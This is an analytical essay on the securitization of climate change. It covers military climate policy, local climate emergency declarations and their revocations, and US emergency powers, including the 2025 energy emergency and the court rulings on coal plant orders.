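The main objection to military climate policy is that armed forces prepare for climate change while burning large amounts of the fuel that causes it. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Climate Investments Would Get $3.1 Billion in Budget* (2022) notes that the Pentagon uses more energy than any other part of the federal government and is one of the largest consumers in the world. One estimate, cited in e-mc2.gr's *NATO Report Outlines Growing Climate Risks to Global Security*, links NATO's military spending in 2023 to about 233 million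 tonnes of carbon. That figure is second-hand and hard to check, partly because governments have long kept military emissions out of the accounts. In 1997, ten years before the Security Council first debated climate change, governments negotiating the Kyoto Protocol exempted these emissions from compulsory reporting and reduction targets. Supporters of the exemption cited national security, according to Climate-Diplomacy's *Climate Security at UNFCCC COPs*.

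Later promises contain similar exceptions. NATO's leaders agreed in 2021 to cut emissions "significantly", but only where this would not impair operational effectiveness, and they asked the secretary general to examine whether the alliance could reach net zero. The US Army's plan, in its budget requests, to run only electric vehicles by 2027 covered just its light non-tactical vehicles, which are cars and vans not used in combat. Money for making existing vehicles, ships and aircraft more efficient fell by more than half between the 2023 and 2024 requests, although some of the work may have moved to the research budget, which also covered hybrid tactical vehicles and a more efficient aircraft design.

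Military planners have their own reasons to save fuel. CNA's board argued in 2007 that forces that need less fuel are more capable and less vulnerable, and it counted lower emissions as an added benefit. This gives armed forces a motive to cut emissions only until further cuts would reduce their fighting power.

Defenders of the military's involvement reply that its real contribution is credibility, because people who would dismiss an environmental campaigner may listen to a general. Sherri Goodman, who founded and ran CNA's board, drew on that credibility when she testified to the Senate Budget Committee. She said she was there to represent "the collective wisdom of the 16 Admirals and Generals" as well as her own views (Goodman 2014, *The Cost of Inaction*). Climate-Diplomacy credits the board's 2007 report with a key part in getting policymakers in Washington to pay attention. A later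 section covers experiments on whether military messengers change the public's mind.

The best evidence for the reply comes from Congress. In 2017, when Republicans controlled both chambers and Trump was president, it passed a defence act that called climate change "a direct threat" to American security, according to the Department of Defense's 2021 analysis. It is hard to imagine that Congress agreeing to such a sentence in an environmental bill. But the act called for adaptation, saying that the Pentagon should prepare its bases and operations for a changing climate. So the generals' credibility had won over some unlikely legislators without bringing them closer to limiting emissions.

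### The American reversal of 2025

Each year the US intelligence agencies send Congress an assessment of the threats that worry them most. The Center for Climate & Security's *New US Intelligence Community Reports Focus on Climate and Ecological Security Risks* (2021) ranked the 2021 assessment among the agencies' sharpest and most urgent warnings on climate to date. The March 2025 assessment left climate change out. The Pentagon, under a new defence secretary, cancelled climate programmes and studies.

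Army Times' *GOP lawmakers suggest DOD cut climate change initiatives from budget* recounts that President Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement in his first week back in office and froze funds for climate initiatives. Congressional appropriators then recommended cuts to the Pentagon's climate work. They could not require these cuts, because Congress had just passed a stopgap spending law that gave the Pentagon far more freedom than usual over its spending. But by then the Pentagon's leaders also wanted to cut climate work.

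The change came from a new president, on whom most of the climate work depended. No new finding about floods or droughts explains it, and the sea level at Hampton Roads had not fallen. The Defense Department wrote the 2014 roadmap under Hagel to comply with two of President Obama's executive orders, and the 2021 analysis under Austin to comply with one of President Biden's. A president can revoke a predecessor's orders with a signature, and Trump revoked one of the two behind the roadmap in 2017 and the one behind the analysis on his first day back in office in 2025.

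Duties that Congress has written into law, such as the requirement to plan for resilience at military bases, are harder to remove because only Congress can repeal them. But the Defense Department was slow to carry out this requirement even under a sympathetic president, so it is unlikely to move faster under a hostile one.

During Trump's first term, by contrast, the Pentagon updated its directive on climate adaptation in 2018 and continued the work without much publicity. This might suggest that quiet technical work survives a change of government and that talk of an "existential threat" makes it a target. But the second Trump administration may also have been more thorough, since it removed climate programmes across the government, including ones that nobody had described in security terms. One reversal is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

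Some of the practical work may have continued without the label "climate". A base commander can still request a microgrid or a higher sea wall and call it resilience or readiness, as budget officials had already shown in 2023. If so, the documents of 2025 overstate how much the Pentagon stopped doing, much as those of 2021 to 2024 overstated how much it had started. Only records from the bases could confirm this. The planning and intelligence work is easier to judge because it consists of producing documents, so when analysts leave climate out of the threat assessment, that part of the work has largely stopped.

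### The British turn of 2026

The British government took up the subject while American agencies were dropping it. In his New York speech of September 2026, Miliband cited the government's recent nature security assessment, which concluded that ecosystems are deteriorating in every region of the world. He wanted climate change to concern "the generals, not just the green campaigners", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's text of the speech.

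Miliband concluded that governments should do three things. They should include climate and nature in their threat assessments and contingency plans, and share information about shocks that can spread through supply chains, financial markets and migration. They should manage those shocks better, with early warning, stronger infrastructure and insurance. And they should cut emissions to limit how severe the shocks become. CNA's board had asked for most of this in 2007, although Miliband put more weight on finance and the loss of nature.

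Miliband, like CNA's board, treated cutting emissions as part of security policy, whereas the Pentagon's 2014 roadmap had left emissions to a separate plan. As evidence of British action, he cited new carbon budgets that require an 87 per cent cut in emissions by 2040, a plan for clean electricity by 2030 and up to £400 million for tropical forests. None of these is a military programme, and he announced no new money or tasks for the armed forces.

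Miliband's background may explain the emphasis. He was climate secretary in 2008 and energy secretary until he became foreign secretary, so he brought a climate policy with him into a department that deals with security. Scholars call this climatization, the process by which climate concerns and experts spread into other fields and change them. Madeleine Alessandri's appointment as special representative went in the other direction, bringing someone from intelligence into climate.

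Miliband's stated aim of widening the coalition for climate action is reasonable and does not mean he doubts the danger. But it helps the case of governments such as India's and Russia's, which already suspected that talk of climate security served other purposes. Such a coalition also may not last. In the United States, the officers who won over a Republican Congress in 2017 could not prevent the cuts of 2025.

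Britain's shift toward treating climate change as a security threat so far consists of an assessment, some speeches and an appointment, which a later government could drop as easily as Trump dropped Biden's orders. The carbon budgets will be harder to undo because they are law, but they are ordinary climate policy and would bind the government in the same way if nobody had called climate change a threat to national security.

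## Follow-up studies: what happened after governments declared a climate emergency

Town and city councils did more than any defence ministry to make "emergency" an official word for climate change. Darebin, a council in the northern suburbs of Melbourne, declared the first climate emergency on 5 December 2016, and more than two thousand public bodies have since done the same. Researchers have been better able to study the effects of these declarations than those of the Pentagon's statements on climate change, because councils publish their minutes and plans, and many declared an emergency while their neighbours did not.

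### How the declarations spread

The idea is older than Darebin's vote. In 2008 the Australian campaigners David Spratt and Philip Sutton argued in *Climate Code Red* that declaring a state of emergency would get governments away from business as usual. A network of local climate groups took up the phrase (Ruiz-Campillo, Castán Broto and Westman, 2021, *Motivations and Intended Outcomes in Local Governments' Declarations of Climate Emergency*). In May 2016 campaigners launched a petition to Australian parliaments and councils. They recalled how quickly countries had restructured their economies in wartime and asked governments to do something similar to bring emissions to zero (the text is on the campaign's website, Climate Emergency Declaration).

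In Darebin, campaigners circulated a petition and ran "climate emergency" candidates in local, state and federal elections, according to Cities Power Partnership's *DCC Climate Emergency Councils Resource* (2019), a guide for other councils. Most council candidates signed the petition before the election and promised to act if elected. In the Copenhagen School's terms, much of the audience had accepted the securitizing move before the council officially made it.

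In the two years after Darebin's declaration, few other local governments made one. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues count six local declarations by June 2018, 26 by the end of that year, 368 by June 2019 and 919 by December 2019.

Many people credit the surge to the special report on 1.5°C of warming that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published in October 2018, but the timing suggests that protests also contributed. Councils made only 20 declarations in the half-year in which the report appeared, and 342 in the next, when Extinction Rebellion took to the streets and pupils went on strike from school. In Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser's *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* (2021), a study of London, one academic recalls that by spring 2019 everybody was talking about 1.5 degrees, and that the large marches of March and April then reached the wider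 public. Extinction Rebellion often cited the IPCC report, although it does not contain the phrase "climate emergency".

National politicians soon followed. On 1 May 2019 the House of Commons unanimously approved a non-binding motion from the Labour opposition, and the European Parliament declared a climate emergency on 28 November. In December 2020 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked every government to declare a climate emergency that would last until the world reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions. Few did so after his request, as the campaign counted 14 national governments that had declared by that month and its current list has 18.

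*10 Years on* (MacAdams, 2026), a page about a campaign webinar of August 2026, gives the latest dated figure for governments at all levels that have declared a climate emergency, "over 2,300". The campaign's undated list has 2,366 jurisdictions in 40 countries. The list had 1,854 in December 2020, so most of the growth came in the first four years.

These totals are rough. Campaigners compile them largely from English-language news, so they probably miss declarations reported in other languages. They also count generously. The campaign lists over 600 councils in the United Kingdom, which has fewer than 400 main local authorities, so the figure must include town or parish councils. It lists 635 in Canada, whereas Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues had counted 84 there in April 2020. It is also unclear whether the totals leave out councils that have since withdrawn their declarations.

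### What a declaration commits a council to

A typical resolution requires officials to draft an action plan and report back within three to six months. The London motions are so alike that Howarth and colleagues suspect they were based on a template. Most note the problem and the 1.5°C goal, list what the borough already does, acknowledge the role of national government and cities, declare the emergency and request money from ministers.

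Declaring a climate emergency does not give a council emergency powers. IEMA's *Local authorities and climate action* notes that British councils do not even have a clear legal duty to tackle climate change. The campaign says it counts only "binding" motions, but elsewhere it describes the declarations as typically non-binding. It probably uses "binding" to mean that a council formally adopted the motion as its policy. The next council can drop the policy with another vote.

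Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues read 300 local declarations from 24 countries and sorted them by the reasons councils gave and the results councils wanted. A third cited international agreements or similar policy, and 24 per cent cited the council's own environmental record. About 22 per cent mentioned pressure from citizens and environmental groups, and 14 per cent mentioned the example of other councils. Only 9 per cent mentioned floods, fires or other climate damage they had already suffered, and 15 per cent gave no reason. Most of the councils were therefore not responding to a local emergency in the ordinary sense.

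Their proposals were mostly modest.

| What the declaration proposed | Declarations (of 300) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning work, such as a climate action plan | 57 | 19% |
| Pressing other levels of government to act | 39 | 13% |
| A specific target for the area | 26 | 9% |
| A new committee, working group or other body | 25 | 8% |
| Limits on the council's own later decisions | 20 | 7% |
| Finding or requesting money | 10 | 3% |
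| Moving away from fossil fuels | 7 | 2% |

Officials in the German town of Villingen-Schwenningen suggested that declaring a climate emergency "would not hurt". Few councils expected so little, but in most cases an action plan had replaced the wartime mobilisation that the 2016 petition called for.

Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues conclude that the declarations neither started a new era of local climate action nor posed the danger some securitization scholars feared. They found no council that used the emergency to justify undemocratic measures, and they deny that climate change had been securitized in these places. A council that set up a new committee and gave the emergency as its reason would arguably count as a successful securitization under Floyd's looser test, but not under Salter's.

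The study is strong evidence of what councils promised but weaker evidence of what they did, because a declaration comes before the action it announces. Its claim that most cities have not adopted plans that go much further than their existing ones is therefore stronger than the documents support, and the study acknowledges that it has no evidence of later changes in local government. The sample also leaves out smaller places in the six countries with the most declarations, including Britain, which accounts for 44 per cent of all declarations.

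### Rhetoric and means in London

Howarth and colleagues looked more closely at London, where 28 of the 32 boroughs declared an emergency between January 2019 and January 2020. They interviewed 16 people from universities, public bodies and civil society groups who knew the process well.

The interviewees most often credited local activists, who packed the public galleries at council meetings. Interviewees also described rivalry between boroughs. One interviewee called it "a bit of a copycat thing" and doubted that councils had thought much about their dates for reaching net zero. Of the 28 boroughs, 26 set a net-zero date. Most chose 2030, although Tower Hamlets chose 2025 and Hackney chose 2040.

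A borough can insulate its own offices and replace its vehicles, but it has little control over power stations, trains or most private homes. Several interviewees therefore called the declarations statements of intent, or feared they were only gestures. One policy specialist said a city authority "just doesn't have the levers" to reach net zero. In a chapter on local declarations, the geographer Ian Bailey likewise argues that councils need supportive national policy, more powers and more money before they can deliver on them.

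Almost all the boroughs promised to cut emissions, but only three of the 28 declarations mentioned adaptation, which means preparing for heat, floods and other effects of climate change. Boroughs have more influence over adaptation than over warming. Councils already help respond to floods, and adaptation would protect their own residents, while one borough's emissions cuts would reduce warming only slightly and do almost nothing for the borough itself. Howarth and colleagues accept that focusing on emissions makes sense for a global emergency, but they think councils could gain more from adaptation.

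In sixteen interviews, insiders disagreed about the declarations. Some thought the declarations had brought local action together. One policy specialist thought nearly every borough was doing more than before, including those that had avoided the word "emergency".

### Plans on paper

A larger study, published in May 2025, followed the state of Victoria, where 39 of the 79 councils had declared a climate emergency by the end of 2022. *Beyond the words*, a summary by the campaigner Aidt, reports that 34 of those 39 then drew up dedicated climate action plans. The researchers also checked 38 plans for five elements they considered necessary for far-reaching change. The first was cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, and the others were cooperation, biodiversity, Indigenous knowledge and justice. Thirty plans mentioned all five, but many dealt with the last few only briefly.

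Of the 39 councils that declared an emergency, 34 wrote a climate plan, the first thing they had promised. That rate would be more informative if compared with the rate among the 40 councils that had not declared, some of which probably wrote climate plans too. All but one of the declaring councils also belonged to regional alliances that help their members with climate policy, so the alliances may have contributed. Aidt, who supports declarations, lists whether emissions are falling as an open question.

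Another Victorian study did compare councils that had declared an emergency with councils that had not. *Implications of declaration of climate emergency on Australian local government policy* (2025) used a language model to search more than 90 policy documents for signs of "climate emergency mode", a set of features that earlier researchers had defined. Councils that had declared showed more of these features, and the study concludes that declarations go beyond symbolic politics. That conclusion is too strong, because a council that has declared an emergency and told its staff to write an emergency plan will tend to produce a document with these features.

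British councils kept their promises less evenly. Over 75 per cent of local authorities had declared a climate emergency, according to Gudde, Oakes and colleagues (2021) in *The role of UK local government in delivering on net zero*. Climate Emergency UK, which scores councils' climate plans, found that 84 councils had published no plan, according to The MJ, a local government magazine. Councils in England and Scotland scored 46 per cent on average, those in Wales 31 per cent and those in Northern Ireland 25 per cent. An environmental law charity found many examples of good work but also many councils whose action "does not match the rhetoric", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric*. Many had set a target without milestones or any way to monitor progress, and the charity struggled to find out what some were doing.

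### Did the declaration cause anything?

Campaigners claim that the declarations have large effects. Climate Emergency Declaration cites an estimate that British declarations and the plans that followed will prevent about 2.5 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050, but it does not explain who made the estimate or how. Checking such a claim would require knowing what the same councils would have done without declaring an emergency.

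Comparing councils that declared an emergency with councils that did not is hard, because councils that care about climate change are more likely to declare. Suppose there are 100 councils, and declaring has no effect on emissions. Half are keen and would cut emissions by 4 per cent a year, and half are reluctant and would cut them by 1 per cent. Forty of the keen councils and ten of the reluctant ones declare an emergency.

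| | Keen councils (4% a year) | Reluctant councils (1% a year) | Average yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 40 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Did not declare | 10 | 40 | 1.6% |

Councils that declared a climate emergency cut emissions more than twice as fast as those that did not, but they were already doing so before they declared. The difference alone therefore does not show that the declarations had an effect.

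Something similar seems to have happened in Britain. Carbon Copy's *Where Ambition Leads To More Action* reports that emissions per person fell by 9.3 per cent between 2017 and 2019 in areas aiming for net zero by 2030, compared with 5.9 per cent in areas aiming for 2050. Carbon Copy, which promotes local climate projects, acknowledges that it cannot prove cause and effect. British councils made most of their declarations between December 2018 and October 2019 and often set their targets at the same time, so much of the fall must have happened before the targets were set.

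The London borough of Bromley refused to declare a climate emergency, but it set a target of 2029, earlier than any London borough that did declare one except Tower Hamlets. The dates are not strictly comparable, because some councils' targets cover only their own operations while others cover the whole area. Still, a study that sorted boroughs by their declarations would put Bromley among the laggards.

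Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing changes, a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the declaring places changed after they declared, then subtract the change in the other places over the same period. In the example above, neither group changes its pace, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. If declaring had added half a percentage point to each council's yearly cut, the estimate would be half a percentage point.

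In *Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?*, Maennig and Rohde (2025) tested whether people in German districts bought more electric cars where the district had declared an emergency. They found no significant difference in registrations from 2015 to 2023. This is evidence against the idea that a declaration changes how residents behave. It does not settle whether declarations change what councils do, since electric car registrations would not reflect measures such as insulating schools.

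Searches found no study of this kind on emissions or council spending. Such a study would also be difficult because the method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the declarations. Green parties proposed many of the declarations, and an election that gives them more seats may also bring cycle lanes and new building rules. The estimated effect of the declaration would then include the effects of the election.

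*Crisis as catalyst?* suggests judging declarations less by whether their promises led directly to policies and more by their diffuse effects on how city governments work. For instance, a declaration might give a climate officer more say over the transport budget years later. This is plausible, and a count of plans would miss it. But anyone who relies on diffuse effects should say in advance what would show that they had not occurred, because otherwise no declaration could be judged a failure.

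### Councils that took it back

A council can revoke a climate emergency declaration by majority vote, although the geographer Mike Hulme, cited by Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues, found it hard to see how anyone could undeclare one. Port Macquarie-Hastings in New South Wales declared a climate emergency in March 2021 and revoked the declaration by seven votes to two in February 2022, after local elections. According to Climate Emergency Declaration's *UK* (2025), the council removed the word "emergency" from its climate policy and kept the rest.

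Mornington Peninsula in Victoria went further in April 2025, voting six to five to drop both its declaration and its emergency plan. It had spent about A$11.7 million on the plan in three years, including wages. The deputy mayor, Paul Pingiaro, said he did not deny climate change and wanted measurable results. Supporters of the repeal pointed to an urban forest plan that had cost A$534,000 without any trees being planted. Opponents replied that the emergency plan had coordinated the council's climate work and made someone accountable for it.

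In Britain, the right-wing party Reform UK has led the withdrawal of climate emergency declarations. It won control of Durham and Kent councils in May 2025, and both rescinded their declarations within months. Durham's councillors declared a "social care emergency" instead. A Liberal Democrat councillor objected that the climate programme had saved Durham more than £13 million in a year. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues had warned that the word "emergency" would lose its value if councils used it without acting. Durham shows that it could also lose value because councils can apply it to any cause.

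Newcastle-under-Lyme revoked its declaration in July 2026, as Lepone (2026) reported in *Council calls off climate emergency declaration*. Calgary's council voted 10–5 to revoke its own, after an earlier council had voted 10–4 against doing so in 2025. Western Standard's *Calgary council moves to kill ‘climate emergency’ declaration amid backlash over spending* welcomes the vote but acknowledges that many of the policies and spending commitments remain in place.

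Elections, rather than new findings about the climate, led to most of these votes to withdraw declarations, as with the American reversal of 2025. The votes also provide a rough test of what the declarations had done. In Port Macquarie-Hastings, the climate policy survived without the declaration, so it did not depend on it. In Mornington Peninsula, a plan and a budget had grown around the declaration, and opponents thought both were worth removing. Withdrawals are still few compared with the roughly 2,300 declarations.

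### The "12 years" deadline

In September 2026 Reform councillors in North Northamptonshire proposed to scrap their council's declaration too. One of them, Leon Gibbs, objected to declaring an emergency while working towards a target 24 years away (Barber 2026, *Reform council proposes scrapping climate emergency declaration*). Many campaigners would agree that 2050 is too distant a target for an emergency. They had chosen 2030 as their own target, a year they took from the IPCC's 2018 report.

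The report estimated that human activity had warmed the world by about 1°C, and that at the current rate warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. In modelled scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The year 2030 was a milestone towards one temperature goal. The IPCC did not predict a catastrophe in that year or claim that action would be useless afterwards.

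Journalists got the figure of 12 years by subtracting 2018 from 2030. In its headline on the day of publication, the Guardian said the world had "12 years to limit climate change catastrophe", a loose version of the finding. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez described young people's fear that the world would end in 12 years unless people dealt with climate change, though by then that condition was easy to overlook. Protesters carried the number on placards that spring.

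Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist who helped to write the report, asked protesters to stop suggesting that something globally terrible would happen in 2030. He wrote that bad effects had already begun and that every half a degree of warming mattered. Later in 2019, Shinichiro Asayama, Hulme and three colleagues warned in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* that the public could grow cynical if the date passed without a visible disaster. People who believed in the deadline might also give up once it had passed, or accept risky measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The group wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline publicly.

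The usual reply is that people work to deadlines. An official who must halve emissions by 2030 has to start now, but one who must reach zero by 2050 can leave most of the work to a successor. Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues similarly note that people can hold a council to its target. The British figures on 2030 and 2050 targets fit this view, but they would look the same if councils that were already keener to act had chosen the earlier date.

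Both sides have a case, because they are mostly discussing different kinds of date. A council that misses a target is responsible for the failure, but when a predicted disaster does not arrive, people blame the person who predicted it and may trust the next warning less. "12 years" began as a target date and spread as a prediction of disaster. We don't know whether the cynicism will follow, since 2030 has not come yet.

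Residents will be able to judge the London boroughs that chose a 2030 target by whether they meet it. One person Howarth and colleagues interviewed thought that none of them was doing close to enough. The British government publishes emissions figures for every local area, but with a delay, so the 2030 results will not be available until some time after that year.

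## Emergency powers: who sought them for climate, who used them, and whether they are wise

A council gains no new powers by declaring a climate emergency, but an American president can gain many by declaring a national emergency. Campaigners asked Barack Obama and then Joe Biden to declare one over climate change, but neither did. In January 2025 Donald Trump declared an energy emergency, and his administration used emergency law to keep coal plants open.

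### How the National Emergencies Act works

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to restrain presidents, after some emergencies had stayed in force for decades. The Act itself grants no emergency powers. A president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress, publishing it in the government's official journal and naming the other laws whose powers he intends to use. The Brennan Center, a legal institute, has identified about 150 provisions that a declaration can make available, according to *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026). Many of these provisions set further conditions that the president must also meet.

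The National Emergencies Act does not define "national emergency" or require any evidence of one. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from an American watchdog group, counts more than 40 emergencies still in force. The oldest, declared in November 1979, concerns Iran.

Congress originally meant to keep the power to end an emergency without the president's consent. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule presidents in this way, so the president can now veto a vote to end an emergency. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Both houses voted twice to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. Justice Neil Gorsuch has called the arrangement "a one-way ratchet" that moves power from Congress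 to the president.

Courts rarely decide whether an emergency exists. When an environmental group challenged the border emergency, a federal judge held that Congress had given the courts "no guidance" for judging it. Judges are more willing to consider whether the law cited for a particular action allows it. In 2023, the Supreme Court accepted that COVID-19 had been an emergency but ruled that the law Biden relied on did not let him cancel student debt. The Constitution also limits presidents, because it does not allow any of its provisions to be suspended in an emergency except the right to challenge one's detention in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2020).

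### The declaration that Biden did not make

In April 2016, 350 organisations petitioned Obama to declare a climate emergency and stop crude oil exports, according to Common Dreams' *Legal Petition Pushes President Obama to End Crude Oil Exports* (2016). The demand grew under Biden. In February 2021, Senator Bernie Sanders, who later also called AI a national emergency, and two House members introduced a bill that would have required Biden to use his emergency powers on climate. In 2022, more than 50 lawmakers and 1,000 national groups supported a declaration, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Report Details Key Powers Biden Can Unlock With National Climate Emergency* (2022).

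The Center wanted Biden to stop crude oil exports and offshore drilling, restrict American investment in fossil fuels abroad and speed up the manufacture of renewable energy equipment. *Is Climate Change a National Emergency?* (Nevitt, 2021) raises other possibilities, such as paying for climate infrastructure from the military construction budget and banning imports of illegally logged timber.

| Area | What Biden could have tried | Main limit |
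|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | Restrict exports | Lasts up to a year, then needs renewal |
| Offshore leases | Suspend oil and gas production | The Defense Department must recommend it, and the government must compensate companies |
| International economic powers | Restrict investment in fossil fuels abroad, or timber imports | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Military construction | Build climate infrastructure | Projects must support the armed forces |
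| Defense Production Act | Increase output of renewable energy equipment | Its main powers need no emergency declaration |

The offshore power is the most direct. Soon after Biden took office, Burke, Davis and Hewgley (2021), lawyers at King & Spalding, pointed out that every offshore lease must include a clause letting the government suspend operations during a national emergency. None of these powers would have let Biden set a carbon tax or close the country's coal plants. Legal Planet's *Declaring a Climate Change Emergency* (July 2022) concluded that a declaration would probably be legal and would make some significant powers available, but that it was "not a magic wand".

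Press reports that month suggested that Biden was about to declare a climate emergency, because Senate talks on a climate bill had broken down. On 20 July he called climate change an emergency in a speech at a former coal plant in Massachusetts, but he did not sign a declaration. A week later two Democratic senators announced a deal on what became the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. In August 2023 Biden told an interviewer that, "practically speaking", he had already declared a climate emergency, although he had not legally done so.

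Biden never fully explained his decision, so outsiders have to infer his reasons. He probably worried about fuel prices. Petrol had reached a record of about $5 a gallon that June. Offshore rigs produced almost 16 per cent of American oil, and *Declaring a climate emergency could unlock potent tools for Biden*, an analysis of the options, warned that stopping them suddenly would make fuel prices soar. It also quotes a critic who expected "very little emissions impact" in return. Biden probably also worried about the courts. Three weeks before the speech in Massachusetts, the Supreme Court had limited how far regulators could cut power plant emissions without clear permission from Congress, and it might well have applied the same reasoning to a climate emergency.

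Biden also needed a declaration less than campaigners suggested. In June 2022, without declaring a climate emergency, he had invoked the Defense Production Act to increase production of solar panel parts and heat pumps. The measures that required a declaration, such as suspending offshore drilling, were the most likely to raise prices or end up in court. The case for taking those risks weakened once Congress had agreed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on clean energy.

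### The energy emergency of 2025

Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He called high energy prices an "active threat to the American people", blamed them on inadequate supply and infrastructure, and accused hostile foreign actors of attacking the country's energy system. This was a securitizing move with nearly all the elements of the Copenhagen School's model, including an enemy, which climate change lacks. Trump told agencies to use any lawful emergency powers they had to increase energy production, but his definition of energy left out wind, solar and storage. The Center for Biological Diversity, which had urged Biden to use emergency powers, condemned the declaration as a way to expand drilling and gas exports.

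The Interior Department responded with plans to shorten environmental reviews from up to a year to about 14 days, and from two years to 28 days for projects with significant effects. In May 2025 officials let a uranium mine in Utah reopen and expand 11 days after announcing its review, without asking for public comment. They took 28 days to review the expansion of the Black Butte coal mine in Wyoming, which its owners expect to operate until 2039. Kranz points out that coal from the new part of the mine may take years to reach a power station, so it could do little to relieve a shortage in 2025.

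The Energy Department used a different law, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. It lets the energy secretary order a plant to run when a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or generating facilities, or "other causes" create an emergency. According to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, the department issued 21 such orders between 1977 and 2024, each for a short crisis such as a hurricane or a cold snap. It has issued 61 in the past two years.

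The best-known of these orders concern J.H. Campbell, a 64-year-old coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant. Judge Cornelia Pillard recounts in the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that state regulators and the regional grid operator approved the closure after finding that the replacements would be cleaner, cheaper and more than sufficient. On 23 May 2025, eight days before the closing date, the department ordered the company to keep the plant available for 90 days. It has renewed the order each time it was due to expire. The department has issued similar orders for several other plants. No grid operator or plant owner had formally requested the orders in these cases, although earlier orders had usually followed such a request.

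The plant orders do not legally depend on Trump's declaration. The energy secretary can use section 202(c) without a declaration, and a declaration alone does not satisfy the section's conditions. The department still cited the declaration as evidence of the state of the grid. The declaration therefore worked mainly as an instruction to officials, who then used emergency powers they already had.

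### How far the official texts cite AI

AI became more prominent in the official reasons as the orders continued. In the January declaration Trump warned that demand from "the next generation of technology" would soon make the energy shortage much worse, but he did not mention AI by name. In an April order on the electricity grid he named AI data centres as a cause of rising demand. The department justified its first Campbell order mainly by a possible shortage in the summer of 2025. When it renewed the order in August, it argued that the emergency would probably continue in later years, citing its own forecast of "prolific growth of data centers for the development of AI".

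Data centres are only part of the official case. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (January 2026) formally found a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities "and other causes". But AI helped the department replace a seasonal argument with one that has no obvious end, because data centres will keep using electricity after a heatwave passes. Kranz objects that demand which everyone expects to keep growing is "more 'new normal' and less an 'emergency'", and that a government truly short of power would not exclude wind and solar from the remedy. By mid-August 2026 the administration had committed about $4 billion to paying companies to abandon offshore wind projects, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency’*.

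### What courts and Congress have done since

On 11 September 2026, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously struck down the first Campbell order. The statute expressly covers rising demand and a shortage of plants, as the department had argued, but the judges read those words in light of the word "emergency" and found that no emergency existed. Judge Pillard called the power "a narrow, last-resort backstop" (CBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open*). At the hearing in May, she had asked what would stop an energy secretary from having "carte blanche" to intervene anywhere in the country, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

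The department's own regulations weakened its case. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that they define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply" of electricity, and that the department said when it adopted them that section 202(c) was no substitute for prudent planning by utilities.

The ruling did not close the plant. The department asked the full court to rehear the case, and a group of states led by West Virginia supported the request "at a hard moment for the grid" (Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Michigan and environmental groups opposed it on 18 November (Mehta, 2026, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*). Four days earlier, the department had issued yet another order for Campbell, which runs to 12 February 2027. Energy Secretary Chris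 Wright claimed that keeping such plants available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives" (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*).

Slow court rulings favour the government in such disputes. Each order lasts 90 days, but the judges took almost 16 months to rule on the first. By the end of June 2026, keeping Campbell available had cost a net $259 million, which Consumers Energy is seeking to recover from customers in Michigan and ten other states. The law also protects a company that obeys an order, even if a court later cancels the order.

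The judges left the national energy emergency itself in place. A separate lawsuit by a coalition of states challenges what agencies have done under it, but the states avoided asking a court to rule that no emergency exists. Congress has not ended the emergency either. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against a resolution to end it, and if the resolution had passed, Congress would still have had to overcome a veto. In the previous Congress, members of both parties proposed bills to reform the 1976 Act, but Congress passed none of them.

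The plant orders count as exceptional measures on the three-rung scale because a cabinet member used an emergency law to override state regulators, a grid operator and the owner's plans. No climate declaration anywhere has led to anything comparable.

### When climate policy becomes the threat

Two years before the energy emergency, *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!* (McLaren and Corry 2023) argued that scholars of climate securitization should look for exceptional measures against people who demand climate action or flee the effects of climate change. Most scholars had instead asked whether governments took exceptional measures against climate change itself, and found few. McLaren and Corry found what they call an inverted discourse, which treats a way of life that depends on fossil fuels as the thing to be protected, and climate policy, protest and migration as the threats. Their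 title echoes a remark attributed to President George H. W. Bush at the time of the 1992 Earth Summit.

Their best evidence is about protest. In Britain, after Extinction Rebellion and others blocked roads, the home secretary accused environmental protesters of undermining "our way of life and our freedoms". The Public Order Act of 2023 then made it a crime for protesters to attach themselves to objects in ways that could cause serious disruption, or to interfere with infrastructure such as roads and oil facilities. In the first three months of 2021, American state legislators proposed more than 30 bills to restrict protest, many with direct support from oil and gas companies. After a court in New South Wales jailed a climate activist for disrupting traffic, the state's premier said that protesters who put "our way of life at risk" should be punished severely.

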